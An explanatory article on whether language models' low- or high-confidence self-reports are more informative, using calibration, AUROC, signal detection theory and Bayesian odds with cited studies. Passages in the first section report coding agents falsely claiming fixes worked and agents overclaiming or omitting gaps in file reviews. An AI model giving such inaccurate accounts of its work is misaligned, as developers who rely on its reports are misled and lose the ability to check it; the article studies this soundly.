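# Low and High Confidence in AI Self-Reports: Which Tells You More

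## What is a confidence report, and what would make one trustworthy?

A confidence report is anything in a language model's output that signals how likely its answer is to be right. Suppose a student asks a chatbot when a bridge opened and who designed it. The chatbot answers the first question with "I'm certain it was 1932" and the second with "I'm not sure, but perhaps it was the city engineer". If the student had time to check only one answer, they would almost certainly check the designer, as almost anyone would.

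That choice assumes both that "not sure" is a reason to doubt the designer's name and that "certain" is a reason to leave the date alone. Either assumption can be true without the other. If the model says "certain" about nearly everything, right or wrong, the student has learned something about the designer but almost nothing about the date. The broader claim that language models are usually like this, so that a report of doubt (a low report) deserves more weight than a report of certainty (a high report), combines several hypotheses that need different counts to test.

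### The forms a report takes

The most explicit confidence report is a percentage. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) had six models follow each answer with a whole number from 0 (no confidence) to 100 (absolute certainty). The models used between 15 and 28 of the 101 available values, and each model's three most common values made up 78% to 92% of its reports. Gemini 3.1 Pro reported exactly 100 on 68% of its answers. When Dai and Wang raised the bottom of the scale to 60, the reports stayed bunched near the top. A percentage is therefore less precise than it looks. It works more like a short list of stock phrases, and a reader has to learn what "95" means from a particular model.

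Hedges are the everyday form of confidence report. *Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) uses the linguistic terms "weakeners" for phrases such as "perhaps" and "I think", and "strengtheners" for phrases such as "I'm certain". Readers take each phrase to cover a range of confidence levels. For *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026) asked native speakers of seven languages for the lowest and highest confidence that each phrase could express, and the average range was more than 20 points wide in every language. Japanese readers also gave the most confident phrases lower values than readers of the other six languages did. *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (2026) warns that hedges may reflect a learned style of writing more than the model's actual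 state of knowledge. If a model adds "I may be wrong" to every answer, the phrase doesn't help readers tell which answers are more likely to be wrong.

In a yes/no self-check, the model judges an answer it has already given. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) showed Gemma 3 27B its own answers to trivia questions and asked whether each was correct. It judged 98% of the right answers and 68% of the wrong ones to be correct. Most of this tendency to say yes is response bias, a general tendency to give one report that is separate from any ability to tell right answers from wrong ones.

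A model can also abstain, for example by saying "I don't know". This is the lowest-confidence report possible, and it is hard to score because there is no answer to mark. To find out whether the doubt was justified, an evaluator has to get an answer from the model anyway.

Agents, models that carry out long tasks with tools such as file editors and command lines, also make completion claims, such as that a bug is fixed. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He et al., 2026) describes a developer whose database was missing tables. The agent added code and said that the tables would now exist before anything tried to read them. The developer restarted the server and got the same errors, because the agent's code discarded every command it was supposed to run. Developers who delegate work this way often have little besides the agent's final report to go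 on, and 37% of the 435 reports in the study contained at least one false or unsupported claim.

Many answers carry no marker of confidence, and readers treat these as high-confidence reports. Zhou and colleagues showed 25 people trivia questions about obscure capital cities, with only the opening words of a model's reply, and asked whether they would rely on the answer or look it up. Participants relied on the answer nearly 90% of the time when the reply opened with a strengthener, and just as often when it had a plain opening such as "The answer is." When it opened with a weakener, they chose to look the answer up about 90% of the time. The sample was small and American, but because the answers were hidden, only the wording could sway participants. The paper also found that, without special instructions, just 5% of multiple-choice answers from nine 2023 models carried any marker of confidence.

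An agent's report can also signal high confidence by leaving a gap unmentioned. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked agents to review every file in a folder. They sorted the incomplete reviews into admissions, which disclosed the gap; explicit overclaims, which asserted full coverage; and omissions, which didn't mention the gap. They count both omissions and explicit overclaims as misleading. This seems right, since a reader who asked for every file will assume there is no gap unless the report mentions one. A model therefore gives a high-confidence report by default, unless it discloses a gap or a doubt.

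Researchers also read confidence from signals that users never see, such as the probability a model assigns to its own words or the agreement among several sampled answers. Results for one signal do not carry over to another. On multiple-choice questions, Terranova and colleagues found that word probabilities matched accuracy best and stated percentages matched it worst, with hedges in between. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, point out that users and downstream programs see only the generated text, so they depend on how well the confidence expressed in that text matches accuracy.

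### Calibration and discrimination

A confidence report can be trustworthy in two senses. A model has good calibration when its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that 70% of the answers it marks "70%" are correct. It has good discrimination when its confidence is higher on right answers than on wrong ones, whatever the exact numbers are. As an example, two invented models, Steady and Inflated, each answer 100 questions and get 70 right.

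| Model | Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 70% | 100 | 70 | 70% |
| Inflated | 99% | 60 | 54 | 90% |
| Inflated | 90% | 40 | 16 | 40% |

Steady is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence reports are useless for deciding what to check because it gives every answer the same confidence. Inflated is badly calibrated, since its "90%" answers are wrong more often than right, but a user who has noticed this knows to check those answers.

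Cacioli (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, builds a similar pair and concludes that the standard calibration score rewards the wrong model. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense instead consider ranking measures less useful in deployment, since they ignore whether a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy. The disagreement partly reflects readers' different needs. Someone who sees a single "90%" from an unfamiliar model needs calibration because they have no other number to compare it with, while the student with two answers and time to check one needs discrimination.

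Poor discrimination is also harder to repair than poor calibration. Anyone with a record of Inflated's past answers can fix its calibration by relabelling its "99%" as 90% and its "90%" as 40%, but no relabelling will help Steady. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (Grimbly, 2026) states the general rule that correcting confidence values without changing their order cannot change how well they rank the answers.

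A failure close to Steady's has occurred in real training. Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026), in *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, trained models to decide, before answering, whether to attempt a problem or hand it to a stronger system. One version chose to attempt 82.4% of mathematics problems, close to the 81.8% it could solve. But only 79.0% of its individual decisions were correct, slightly fewer than if it had attempted every problem.

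### Measuring the two

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the usual score for calibration. It sorts answers into bins by stated confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the answers:

ECE = Σ (answers in bin ÷ all answers) × |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|

Steady scores 0. Inflated scores 0.6 × 0.09 + 0.4 × 0.50, or about 0.25. The weighting matters when comparing high and low reports, because rare reports barely affect the total. If a model gives low reports on 5% of its answers and those reports are off by 40 points, they add just 0.02. A good ECE from a model that is nearly always confident is therefore very weak evidence that its low reports are accurate.

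For discrimination the usual score is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as a bet. Draw one right answer and one wrong answer at random, and bet that the right one has the higher confidence. AUROC is how often the bet wins, with a tie counting as half a win:

AUROC = P(right answer has higher confidence) + ½ P(tie)

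A perfect score is 1, and chance is 0.5. Steady scores 0.5 because all its pairs tie. Inflated has 70 × 30 = 2,100 pairs. The right answer has the higher number in 1,296 of them and the two tie in 708, which gives 0.79 when each tie counts as half.

AUROC does not show which of a model's reports is more informative. In its self-check, Gemma says "yes" to 98% of its right answers and 68% of its wrong ones, which gives an AUROC of 0.65. A hypothetical model that says "yes" to 32% of its right answers and 2% of its wrong ones would also score 0.65. Gemma's "no" is more informative than its "yes", while the reverse is true of the hypothetical model.

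The two scores do not always diverge. Dai and Wang's six models fall in the same order on both, from GPT-5.2 (AUROC 0.88, ECE 0.08) down to Qwen3-30B (0.74 and 0.17). The scores can diverge more when they are used to compare different signals from a single model. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (Tao, Yeh and colleagues, 2025) compared six signals from gpt-oss-120b on a set of factual questions. The signal based on the probability of the model's own wording had the best AUROC and the second-worst ECE. Tao and colleagues also count abstentions as zero confidence for AUROC but leave them out of ECE, so a model that abstains often can look quite different on the two.

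### Keeping only the confident answers

Selective prediction puts a confidence report to work. The user sets a threshold, keeps the answers above it, and discards the rest or sends them to a person. Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, give the standard definitions:

Coverage = P(the system keeps the answer)

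Selective risk = P(the answer is wrong, given that the system kept it)

If a user keeps every answer from Inflated, coverage is 100% and selective risk is 30%. Keeping only the "99%" answers cuts coverage to 60% and risk to 10%. Steady doesn't allow this tradeoff, because any threshold keeps all of its answers or none. Plotting risk against coverage at every threshold gives the risk–coverage curve, and *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) describes the area under that curve as a popular one-number summary, where a smaller area is better.

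The curve also shows that the two kinds of mistaken report have different consequences. Low confidence in a right answer reduces coverage, because the user discards the answer or spends time checking it, while high confidence in a wrong answer lets the error through.

### Three readings of the claim

"Low confidence is trustworthy and high confidence is not" could mean that answers marked doubtful are mostly wrong. It could also mean that low stated numbers match accuracy better than high ones do, or that a low report changes the odds that an answer is right more than a high report does. One of these claims can be true when the others are false, as a third invented model, Expert, illustrates. Expert gets 950 of 1,000 questions right. It states 97% confidence on 950 answers, of which 920 are right, and 30% on the other 50, of which 30 are right.

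| Reading | Inflated | Expert |
|---|---|---|
| Doubtful answers are mostly wrong | True: 60% are wrong | False: 40% are wrong |
| Low numbers match accuracy better | False: off by 50 points, against 9 for high | False: off by 30 points, against less than 1 for high |
| A low report shifts the odds more | False, narrowly: by a factor of 3.5, against 3.9 for high | True: by a factor of 12.7, against 1.6 for high |

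When Expert reports low confidence, its answer is still usually right, and the confidence it states is far too low. On two of the readings of "trustworthy", then, its low reports are not trustworthy at all, but they are still very informative. Before seeing a report, a user should expect an answer from Expert to be right 95% of the time. A high report raises that to 97%, and a low one drops it to 60%.

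Whether doubtful answers are mostly wrong depends heavily on the base rate, the share of all answers that are right. Harder questions can make doubtful answers mostly wrong even if the model tells its good answers from its bad ones exactly as well as before. The match between numbers and accuracy can be measured only for reports that are numbers or have been converted into them, and it depends on how the reports are labeled. If we relabel Inflated's "90%" as 40% and leave its "99%" alone, its low numbers match accuracy better than its high ones, although the same answers get the lower number as before.

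The discussion below focuses mainly on how much a confidence report shifts the odds that an answer is right. This shift applies to every form of report, from a percentage to an agent's "done", and isolates what the report adds to what the user already knew about the model. The likelihood ratio measures it by comparing how often a report accompanies right answers with how often it accompanies wrong ones. But even a large shift does not by itself determine what the user should do. After a low report from Expert, the answer is still more likely right than wrong, and whether to check it depends on how much harm an error would do.

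## Why can "unsure" tell you more than "sure"?

When a model says it is sure of almost every answer, that report can barely change what a user should believe. A rare report of doubt can change it much more, and will usually carry more information if the model is more likely to express doubt on wrong answers than on right ones. The difference comes from how rare the report is, so a model that seldom expressed certainty could show the reverse.

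### From a report to new odds

Suppose a model follows each answer with "yes" (the answer is right) or "no" (it isn't). Bayes' rule gives the probability that an answer marked "yes" is right, and the probability that it is wrong:

P(right | yes) = P(right) × P(yes | right) ÷ P(yes)

P(wrong | yes) = P(wrong) × P(yes | wrong) ÷ P(yes)

Dividing one line by the other removes P(yes) and leaves the odds form of the rule:

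P(right | yes) ÷ P(wrong | yes) = [P(right) ÷ P(wrong)] × [P(yes | right) ÷ P(yes | wrong)]

In words, the odds before the report, which come from the base rate, are multiplied by the likelihood ratio to give the odds after it. Replacing "yes" with "no" throughout gives the rule for a low report. Doctors update on test results in the same way. *Diagnostic tests performance indices* gives the example of a test whose positive result multiplies the odds of disease by 10.3 and whose negative result multiplies them by 0.3. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged. Ratios below 1 are easier to read when inverted, so a report with a ratio of 0.1 counts 10 to 1 against the answer.

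Gemma 3 27B's self-check shows how unequal the two ratios can be. Kumaran and colleagues put 7,227 trivia questions to the model, which got 75.5% of them right. Since Gemma then accepted 98% of its right answers and 68% of its wrong ones, 1,000 typical answers would divide like this:

| Gemma's verdict | Right answers | Wrong answers | Total | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes" | 740 | 167 | 907 | 82% |
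| "No" | 15 | 78 | 93 | 16% |
| All | 755 | 245 | 1,000 | 75.5% |

These counts and the ratios below are calculated from the published rates and do not appear in the paper. A "yes" has a likelihood ratio of 0.98 ÷ 0.68, or 1.44. It raises the odds that the answer is right from 3.1:1 to 4.4:1, and the probability from 75.5% to about 82%. A "no" has a likelihood ratio of 0.02 ÷ 0.32, or 1/16, and lowers the probability from 75.5% to about 16%.

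The figure of 16 is imprecise because it depends on the 2% of right answers that Gemma rejected, and rounding a number that small can change the ratio a lot. Other statistics in the paper imply that Gemma accepted about 98.5% of its right answers and 69% of its wrong ones. At those rates, Gemma is about 21 times as likely to say "no" to a wrong answer as to a right one, and an answer it rejects has about a 13% chance of being right. The ratio for "yes" hardly changes.

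A "no" from Gemma is good evidence of an error, but it doesn't mean Gemma can fix the error. When Kumaran and colleagues asked for the correct answer after the self-check, Gemma changed 97% of the wrong answers it had rejected, but only about a third of the replacements were right. A user who sees a "no" is better off looking the answer up elsewhere, since Gemma's second attempt is probably wrong too.

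A user also can't multiply the ratios from several reports on one answer unless the reports are independent of each other among right answers and among wrong ones. Gemma had stated a confidence level with each answer before the self-check. Among its wrong answers, those it later accepted tended to have higher stated confidence than those it rejected, with an AUROC above 0.7. The two reports often miss the same errors, so the ratio for a "yes" is below 1.44 when Gemma has already marked the answer "almost certain".

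### Why the rarer report moves belief further

The right answers marked "yes" and the right answers marked "no" together make up all the right answers. The two probabilities after a report must therefore average back to the base rate, weighted by how often the model gives each report:

P(right) = P(yes) × P(right | yes) + P(no) × P(right | no)

Rearranging this shows how the two shifts in belief compare:

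Rise after "yes" ÷ fall after "no" = P(no) ÷ P(yes)

Gemma said "yes" to 90.7% of its answers and "no" to 9.3%, so the fall after a "no" has to be almost ten times as large as the rise after a "yes". The fall is 59 points and the rise is 6.

The same equation limits how reliable a "yes" can be. At best, a model that accepts 907 of 1,000 answers rejects only wrong ones. All 755 right answers are then among the 907, so an accepted answer has an 83% chance of being right. Gemma's 82% is close to this ceiling. Choosing the 93 rejections better would add little more than a percentage point, and only a model that rejected more answers could give a much more reliable "yes".

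However, the equation gives only the relative size of the two shifts. Both would be zero if the model picked its 93 rejections at random. *Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports results close to this for six models that answered questions about medical images and then judged their own answers. On average the models accepted 71% of their wrong answers, about as many as Gemma did, but they rejected far more of their right answers than Gemma did. The averages for the five sets of questions imply that the models accepted only 80% to 88% of right answers. A "no" therefore multiplies the odds that an answer is wrong by between 1.2 and 2.6, depending on the set, while a "yes" multiplies the odds that it is right by at most 1.3. The "no" is still the stronger evidence in every set, but a doctor would be unwise to rely on either.

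### Sensitivity and response bias

Signal detection theory explains why Gemma's "no" is so much more useful than the medical models' "no". The theory supposes that a model has some amount of evidence that each answer is right, with more evidence on average for right answers than for wrong ones. The model says "yes" whenever the evidence passes a cutoff. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) gives the standard formulas for measuring the two parts of this process. If H is the share of right answers that the model accepts and F is the share of wrong answers that it accepts, then

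d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

where z turns a share into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. Sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the average evidence for right answers and for wrong ones. The criterion, c, measures response bias. It is 0 when the cutoff lies halfway between the two averages, and negative when the model leans towards "yes".

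Kumaran and colleagues report a d′ of 1.67 and a c of −1.34 for Gemma. Moving the cutoff while keeping d′ fixed isolates the effect of the bias. The table starts from these reported values, so Gemma's row differs slightly from the rounded figures above.

| Response bias | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | A "yes" counts | A "no" counts | Right after "yes" | Right after "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
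| Towards "yes", as in Gemma | 98.5% | 69% | 1.4 to 1 for | 21 to 1 against | 81% | 13% |
| None | 80% | 20% | 4 to 1 for | 4 to 1 against | 92% | 44% |
| Equally strong towards "no" | 31% | 1.5% | 21 to 1 for | 1.4 to 1 against | 98% | 68% |

If a model has no bias toward "yes" or "no", either report shifts the odds that its answer is right by a factor of about 4. If it rarely says "yes", the asymmetry reverses and "yes" tells you more than "no", although the model is no better or worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. The same reversal occurs in medicine. *From blue November to broader diagnosis* compares two tests for a patient who has a 50% chance of being ill. The first detects 98% of sick people and correctly clears 80% of healthy people, so a positive result raises the chance of illness to 83% and a negative one lowers it to 2.4%. The second detects 80% of sick people and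 clears 98% of healthy people, so a positive result raises the chance to 97.6%, but a negative one lowers it only to 16.9%.

The 4 to 1 figure is based on the assumption that the evidence for right answers and the evidence for wrong answers are equally spread out. Cacioli tested this for four smaller models, using the probabilities they assigned to their own words, and found that one spread was between 0.78 and 1.18 times the other. If the ratio for Gemma's self-check fell in the same range, the figure for an unbiased report would be between 3.3 and 5.3 to 1, and the broad pattern in the table would still hold.

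You can also find the stronger report without using bell curves. The "no" is stronger when (1 − F) ÷ (1 − H) is larger than H ÷ F. Multiplying out gives F(1 − F) > H(1 − H), and for any model with H above F this reduces to H + F > 1. So the "no" is stronger when the share of right answers the model accepts and the share of wrong answers it accepts add up to more than 100%, which is also when c is negative.

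Gemma's shares add up to 166%. Kumaran and colleagues tested a smaller model, Qwen 2.5 7B, the same way. It accepted 95% of its right answers and 50.4% of its wrong ones, which add up to 145%. It was about 10 times as likely to say "no" to a wrong answer as to a right one, but only 1.9 times as likely to say "yes" to a right answer as to a wrong one.

The asymmetry disappeared when Gemma did a different task. Kumaran and colleagues had it label how pairs of sentences relate to each other, and analysed the 3,395 items in the "neutral" category. Gemma accepted 54.7% of its right answers and 33.9% of its wrong ones, rates that add up to 89%. A "yes" therefore favours the answer being right by 1.6 to 1, and a "no" favours it being wrong by only 1.5 to 1, which leaves an answer marked "no" about as likely to be right as wrong. Kumaran and colleagues had excluded the other two categories because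 Gemma accepted nearly everything in them, so its behaviour on the neutral items isn't typical even of this task. But those items do show that Gemma doesn't always combine a weak "yes" with a strong "no".

It makes sense for a model that is usually right to lean somewhat towards "yes". With Gemma's sensitivity and base rate, verdicts would be most accurate at a cutoff of about c = −0.67, half of Gemma's actual bias. At that cutoff, a "yes" would be about twice as likely when the answer is right as when it is wrong, and a "no" would be almost 9 times as likely when the answer is wrong. So even a self-check tuned only for accuracy would have a more informative "no" on questions the model mostly gets right. On questions it mostly gets wrong, the best cutoff would lean towards "no", and a "yes" would be more informative.

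The bias also depends on the prompt. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) asked models whether a human or an AI had written various German texts, and told them how common each kind was. Changing the stated proportions shifted the models' answers, and most post-trained models (raw models trained further to act as assistants) shifted more than the change in the odds justified. If self-checks respond the same way, telling a model that it often makes mistakes could change how informative its "no" is.

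### Judging answers the model did not write

Gemma's bias shrank when the wrong answers came from another model. For 1,929 of the trivia questions, Kumaran and colleagues had GPT-4o write a plausible wrong answer, a related but clearly wrong one, and one from an unrelated subject. They also changed the prompt to call the answer "the candidate's" instead of "yours".

| Source of the wrong answers | Wrong answers accepted | d′ | c |
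|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma itself | 59% | 1.78 | −1.14 |
| GPT-4o, plausible | 31% | 2.57 | −0.78 |
| GPT-4o, clearly wrong | 11% | 3.07 | −0.33 |
| GPT-4o, unrelated | 2% | 5.08 | −0.14 |

Gemma accepted at least 97% of right answers throughout, so its "yes" became far more informative. If all wrong answers were as absurd as the unrelated ones, Gemma would be almost 50 times as likely to say "yes" to a right answer as to a wrong one.

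Kumaran and colleagues describe the bias in one place as specific to answers that Gemma generated, and in another as a result of how hard an answer is to judge. Difficulty must explain much of the pattern, because Gemma accepted GPT-4o's three sets of answers at very different rates even though it wrote none of them. Difficulty may also explain the gap between Gemma's own errors and GPT-4o's plausible ones. Gemma's errors all come from questions it failed, but it had already answered most of the questions used for GPT-4o's errors correctly, so it could reject a wrong answer by comparing it with the one it knew.

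The criterion c may have shrunk without Gemma becoming stricter, because it measures the cutoff from the midpoint between right and wrong answers. When wrong answers become easier to reject, that midpoint moves away from the right answers, and c moves towards zero even if the cutoff stays the same. The steady 97% suggests that the cutoff hardly moved.

Jin and colleagues ran a better-controlled test of whether models judge their own errors more leniently. Each of their six models judged wrong answers from all six without knowing which model had produced them. After adjusting for how lenient each model was in general and how convincing each model's errors were, they found that all six accepted their own errors more readily than the others' errors. The odds of acceptance were between 2.3 and 8.5 times as high.

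A better explanation is that the models made the same mistake twice, since they could not have been favouring their own work by name. When Jin and colleagues had the models answer the questions again without seeing the earlier wrong answer, the new answer matched the old error or was compatible with it 79% of the time. A self-check has to catch errors the model is prone to repeat, and each one it misses becomes a false "yes".

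### The base-rate trap

As with the invented model Expert, an answer can still be more likely right than wrong after a strong "no". Suppose a model gets 98% of easy questions right, and its self-check accepts right and wrong answers at the same rates as Gemma's. Out of 10,000 answers, it would reject 64 of the 200 wrong ones and 196 of the 9,800 right ones. An answer marked "no" would be about 75% likely to be right, and a user who threw out every such answer would lose about three right answers for each wrong one removed.

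| Answers right before any report | Right after "yes" | Right after "no" |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 38% | 3% |
| 75.5% | 82% | 16% |
| 94% | 96% | 49% |
| 98% | 98.6% | 75% |

The likelihood ratios are the same in every row. A "no" that is 16 times as likely when the answer is wrong as when it is right makes the answer more likely wrong than right only if the base rate of right answers is below 16/17, or about 94%. On hard questions, people can go wrong by trusting a "yes". If a model is right 30% of the time, its answer is still more likely wrong than right after a "yes".

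Medical students learn that a negative result on a highly sensitive test rules out the disease. This rule has a similar weakness. *Questioning the "SPIN and SNOUT" rule in clinical testing* argues that it holds only when the disease is fairly uncommon among the patients tested.

A self-check could avoid this problem by adjusting its cutoff to the questions. If it returned "no" only when an answer was more likely wrong than right, most rejected answers would be wrong at any base rate, but it would reject very few answers to easy questions. Users can't assume that a model makes this adjustment, so they need at least a rough idea of how often it is right on questions like theirs before they can turn a "no" into a probability.

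### Advice that runs against a leaning

People often reason similarly about each other. If a car dealer who praises nearly every car on the lot warns a customer off one, the customer has good reason to listen. Political scientists have developed this idea into a theory of advice. Calvert, in *The Value of Biased Information* (1985), used a model of imperfect advice to show that a rational decision maker may do well to be selective about whom to consult. Myers, in *When biased advice is a good thing* (1998), applied the argument to foreign policy, where an unexpected recommendation from a biased adviser can alert a leader to dangers in a way that a neutral adviser's cannot.

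The model that Knight and Chiang (2008), in *Media Bias and Influence*, built for newspaper endorsements has almost the same structure as signal detection theory. A newspaper receives a noisy signal of how much better the Democratic candidate is than the Republican, and endorses the Democrat if the signal passes a threshold t. A left-leaning paper has a low threshold. Readers know the threshold but see only the endorsement, and the amount by which they should revise their view of the candidates is proportional to

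φ(t) ÷ [1 − Φ(t)] after an endorsement of the Democrat

φ(t) ÷ Φ(t) after an endorsement of the Republican

where φ is the height of the standard bell curve at t and Φ is the share of the curve below t. Take a paper with a threshold of −1, which endorses the Democrat 84% of the time. Its Democratic endorsements have a weight of 0.29 and its Republican ones a weight of 1.53, more than five times as much. Multiplying each weight by how often the paper makes that endorsement gives 0.24 in both cases, which is the averaging rule again.

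Knight and Chiang compared the voting intentions of newspaper readers before and after endorsements in the 2000 and 2004 US presidential elections. Readers responded more to endorsements that went against a paper's leaning. *Endorsements matter but voters are wise to media bias* (2011) gives examples from 2000. The Denver Post endorsed Al Gore, which had only a 35% chance of happening under the model, and persuaded about 3% of its readers to switch. The Dallas Morning News endorsed George W. Bush and persuaded less than 1%.

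Knight and Chiang assign each newspaper a threshold, and their result holds whether that threshold reflects ideology, commercial pressure or habit. The argument can therefore apply to a language model without assuming that the model wants to seem confident. Research on cheap talk, meaning messages that don't in themselves benefit or harm the sender, does start from motives. In *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982), a well-informed sender chooses a message knowing that the receiver's response will affect them both. The sender reveals only the broad range in which the truth lies. Cheap talk can thus be informative, to a degree that depends on what the sender stands to gain. For a language model, the closest equivalent to that gain is whatever its training rewarded.

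The argument from bias depends on several assumptions, most importantly that false reports run mostly in one direction. Charness, Oprea and Yuksel (2018), in *How Do People Choose Between Biased Information Sources?*, had people guess the colour of a ball with help from computerised advisers. One kind of adviser reported every green ball as "green", but also reported about 30% of orange balls as "green". Its "orange" reports were therefore always correct. Gemma's self-check on trivia has a similar but less extreme bias. Its "no" would be conclusive if it never rejected a right answer, but it rejects 2% of them, which lowers the ratio to about 16 to 1.

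Another kind of adviser in the experiment never said anything false, but stayed silent more often about one colour than the other. Whichever colour it favoured, only its silence needed careful weighing. If it named 70% of green balls and only 30% of orange ones, its silence counted 2.3 to 1 in favour of orange. A coding agent that describes some gaps in its work and leaves out others is more like this adviser. Its admissions deserve belief because it rarely invents gaps, and its bias matters mainly when a report mentions none.

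The listener must also know which way the speaker leans and how strongly. Newspaper readers can learn a paper's leaning over years, but a model's leaning can change with the task, the prompt and further training.

The argument would fail for a model trained to hedge, because expressing doubt would no longer go against its tendency. If Gemma kept its self-check but also learned to express doubt about a random 30% of the answers it would otherwise accept, it would doubt 237 right answers and 128 wrong ones out of 1,000. An answer marked doubtful would then have a 65% chance of being right, up from 16%, and wrong answers would be only 1.7 times as likely as right ones to be marked doubtful. An accepted answer would still have an 82% chance of being right, because the random hedges would remove right and wrong answers from that group in equal proportion.

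## How often are models wrong when they say they are sure?

In tests published between December 2025 and October 2026, models were wrong in 15% to 80% of the cases where they reported high confidence. Much of that spread comes from differences in task difficulty, so the error rate among high-confidence answers means little until you compare it with the error rate among all the model's answers.

### Forecasts made with more than 90% confidence

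In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nel (2025) asked five models 300 yes/no questions from Kalshi, a regulated US exchange where people trade contracts on future events. All the questions closed in October or November 2025, too late for the models to have seen the outcomes in training. Each model answered "yes" or "no" and gave a number from 0 to 100. In the prompt, Nel instructed the models to be calibrated and explained what that meant.

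Nel's main result is that the models were wrong 27% of the time when they expressed more than 90% confidence. (The plain average of the five models' error rates is 25%.) A well-calibrated model would have been wrong less than 10% of the time.

| Model | Wrong overall | Wrong above 70% | Wrong above 80% | Wrong above 90% | A report above 90% counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 31% | 27% | 23% | 21% | 1.7 to 1 for |
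| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 36% | 25% | 24% | 15% | 3.2 to 1 for |
| GPT-5.2 | 35% | 30% | 28% | 28% | 1.4 to 1 for |
| Kimi-K2 | 33% | 26% | 30% | 31% | 1.1 to 1 for |
| Qwen3-235B | 34% | 32% | 33% | 32% | 1.1 to 1 for |

The last column, which is not in the paper, gives the likelihood ratio calculated from these error rates. For Kimi-K2 and Qwen3 the ratio is close to 1, so a user who saw "95%" from either model learned almost nothing about whether that forecast was right. Kimi-K2 was wrong slightly more often when its stated confidence was above 90% than when it was above 70%.

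DeepSeek's high-confidence reports look much better, but there were only 34 of them. Five were wrong (15%), and two more errors would have raised its error rate to about the same level as Claude's.

The questions were also hard. A forecaster who always answered "no" would have been right 60% of the time, and the models were right only 64% to 69% of the time. A forecaster should seldom be more than 90% confident on questions like these, but GPT-5.2 was that confident on about a third of them.

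The paper's much more alarming figure, that GPT-5.2 was right on only 34% of the forecasts in its top confidence band, is almost certainly an artefact. The prompt asked for the probability that the outcome would be "yes", but GPT-5.2 answered "no" 231 times and gave a number below 50 only once, so it was evidently rating its own answer. The 34% is the share of questions in that band that resolved as "yes", which means a confident and correct "no" counts against the model. DeepSeek also seems to have rated its own answer on many questions. The error rates in the table avoid the problem because they compare each model's answer with the outcome.

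### Brier scores and the random baseline

ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, tested 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions that they wrote themselves and kept private. The questions cover spatial puzzles, exact arithmetic, word recall (such as the fifth word of a particular chapter of a Harry Potter book) and facts that no model could know, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. Each model chose one of four options and gave the probability, from 0 to 100, that its choice was right.

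They scored the models with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome:

Brier score = average of (stated probability − outcome)²

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better. A wrong answer given at 95% confidence adds 0.90 to the total being averaged, while a wrong answer given at 25% adds 0.06. Someone who guesses at random among four options and always says "25%" scores 0.1875 on average.

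Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tied for best at 0.103. Five models did worse than the random guesser, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite came last at 0.367 even though it got 55% of the questions right.

Losing to a random guesser is less damning than it sounds, because the baseline is harder to beat than it looks. A model that is right 60% of the time and always says "60%" is perfectly calibrated, yet it scores 0.24, because its outcomes are harder to predict than those of a model that is nearly always wrong. A fairer test is whether a model beat the score it would have got by stating its own overall accuracy every time. That score is accuracy × (1 − accuracy). By that test, 12 of the 15 models gained something from varying their confidence. The three that did not were Gemini 2.5 Pro (0.213, against 0.212 for a constant report), Claude Sonnet 4 (0.251 against 0.244) and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite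 (0.367 against 0.247).

A Brier score doesn't show how often high-confidence answers are wrong, because low confidence in right answers also makes the score worse. A right answer given at 25% confidence adds a penalty of 0.56. On the unknowable questions, the stronger models often reported 25% confidence although their guesses were right more often than that. But ffrench-Constant and colleagues attribute most of Flash-Lite's poor score to severe overconfidence on the spatial and word-recall questions. Nearly all its confidence reports were either near 25% or between 80% and 100%. Opus 4.6 used the whole scale and reported clearly higher confidence for its right answers than for its wrong ones.

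Anthropic's Opus models improved from 0.191 (version 4.1) to 0.149 (4.5) and 0.103 (4.6). A volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105, so the best models roughly matched this one person. But a recent release date doesn't guarantee usable confidence reports, since Flash-Lite was among the newest models tested.

### When nearly every answer gets top marks

Confidence is saturated when a model gives almost every answer its highest rating. Pandey, Pandey and Raghu (2026), in *Confidently Wrong, Silently So*, found an extreme case in the small on-device model that Apple offers to app developers. On factual questions, the model reported an average confidence of 98.8 out of 100, but its AUROC was 0.47, no better than chance. In two further tests that allowed free-text answers, its AUROC was 0.53 on trivia and 0.52 on school mathematics.

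Pandey and colleagues found that of 3,019 short answers the model had given with a confidence of at least 80, 2,161 (72%) were wrong. The error rate was this high mostly because the questions were hard for a model with only about 3 billion parameters. A larger model that also marked nearly everything "99" could be wrong far less often without its confidence reports being any more informative.

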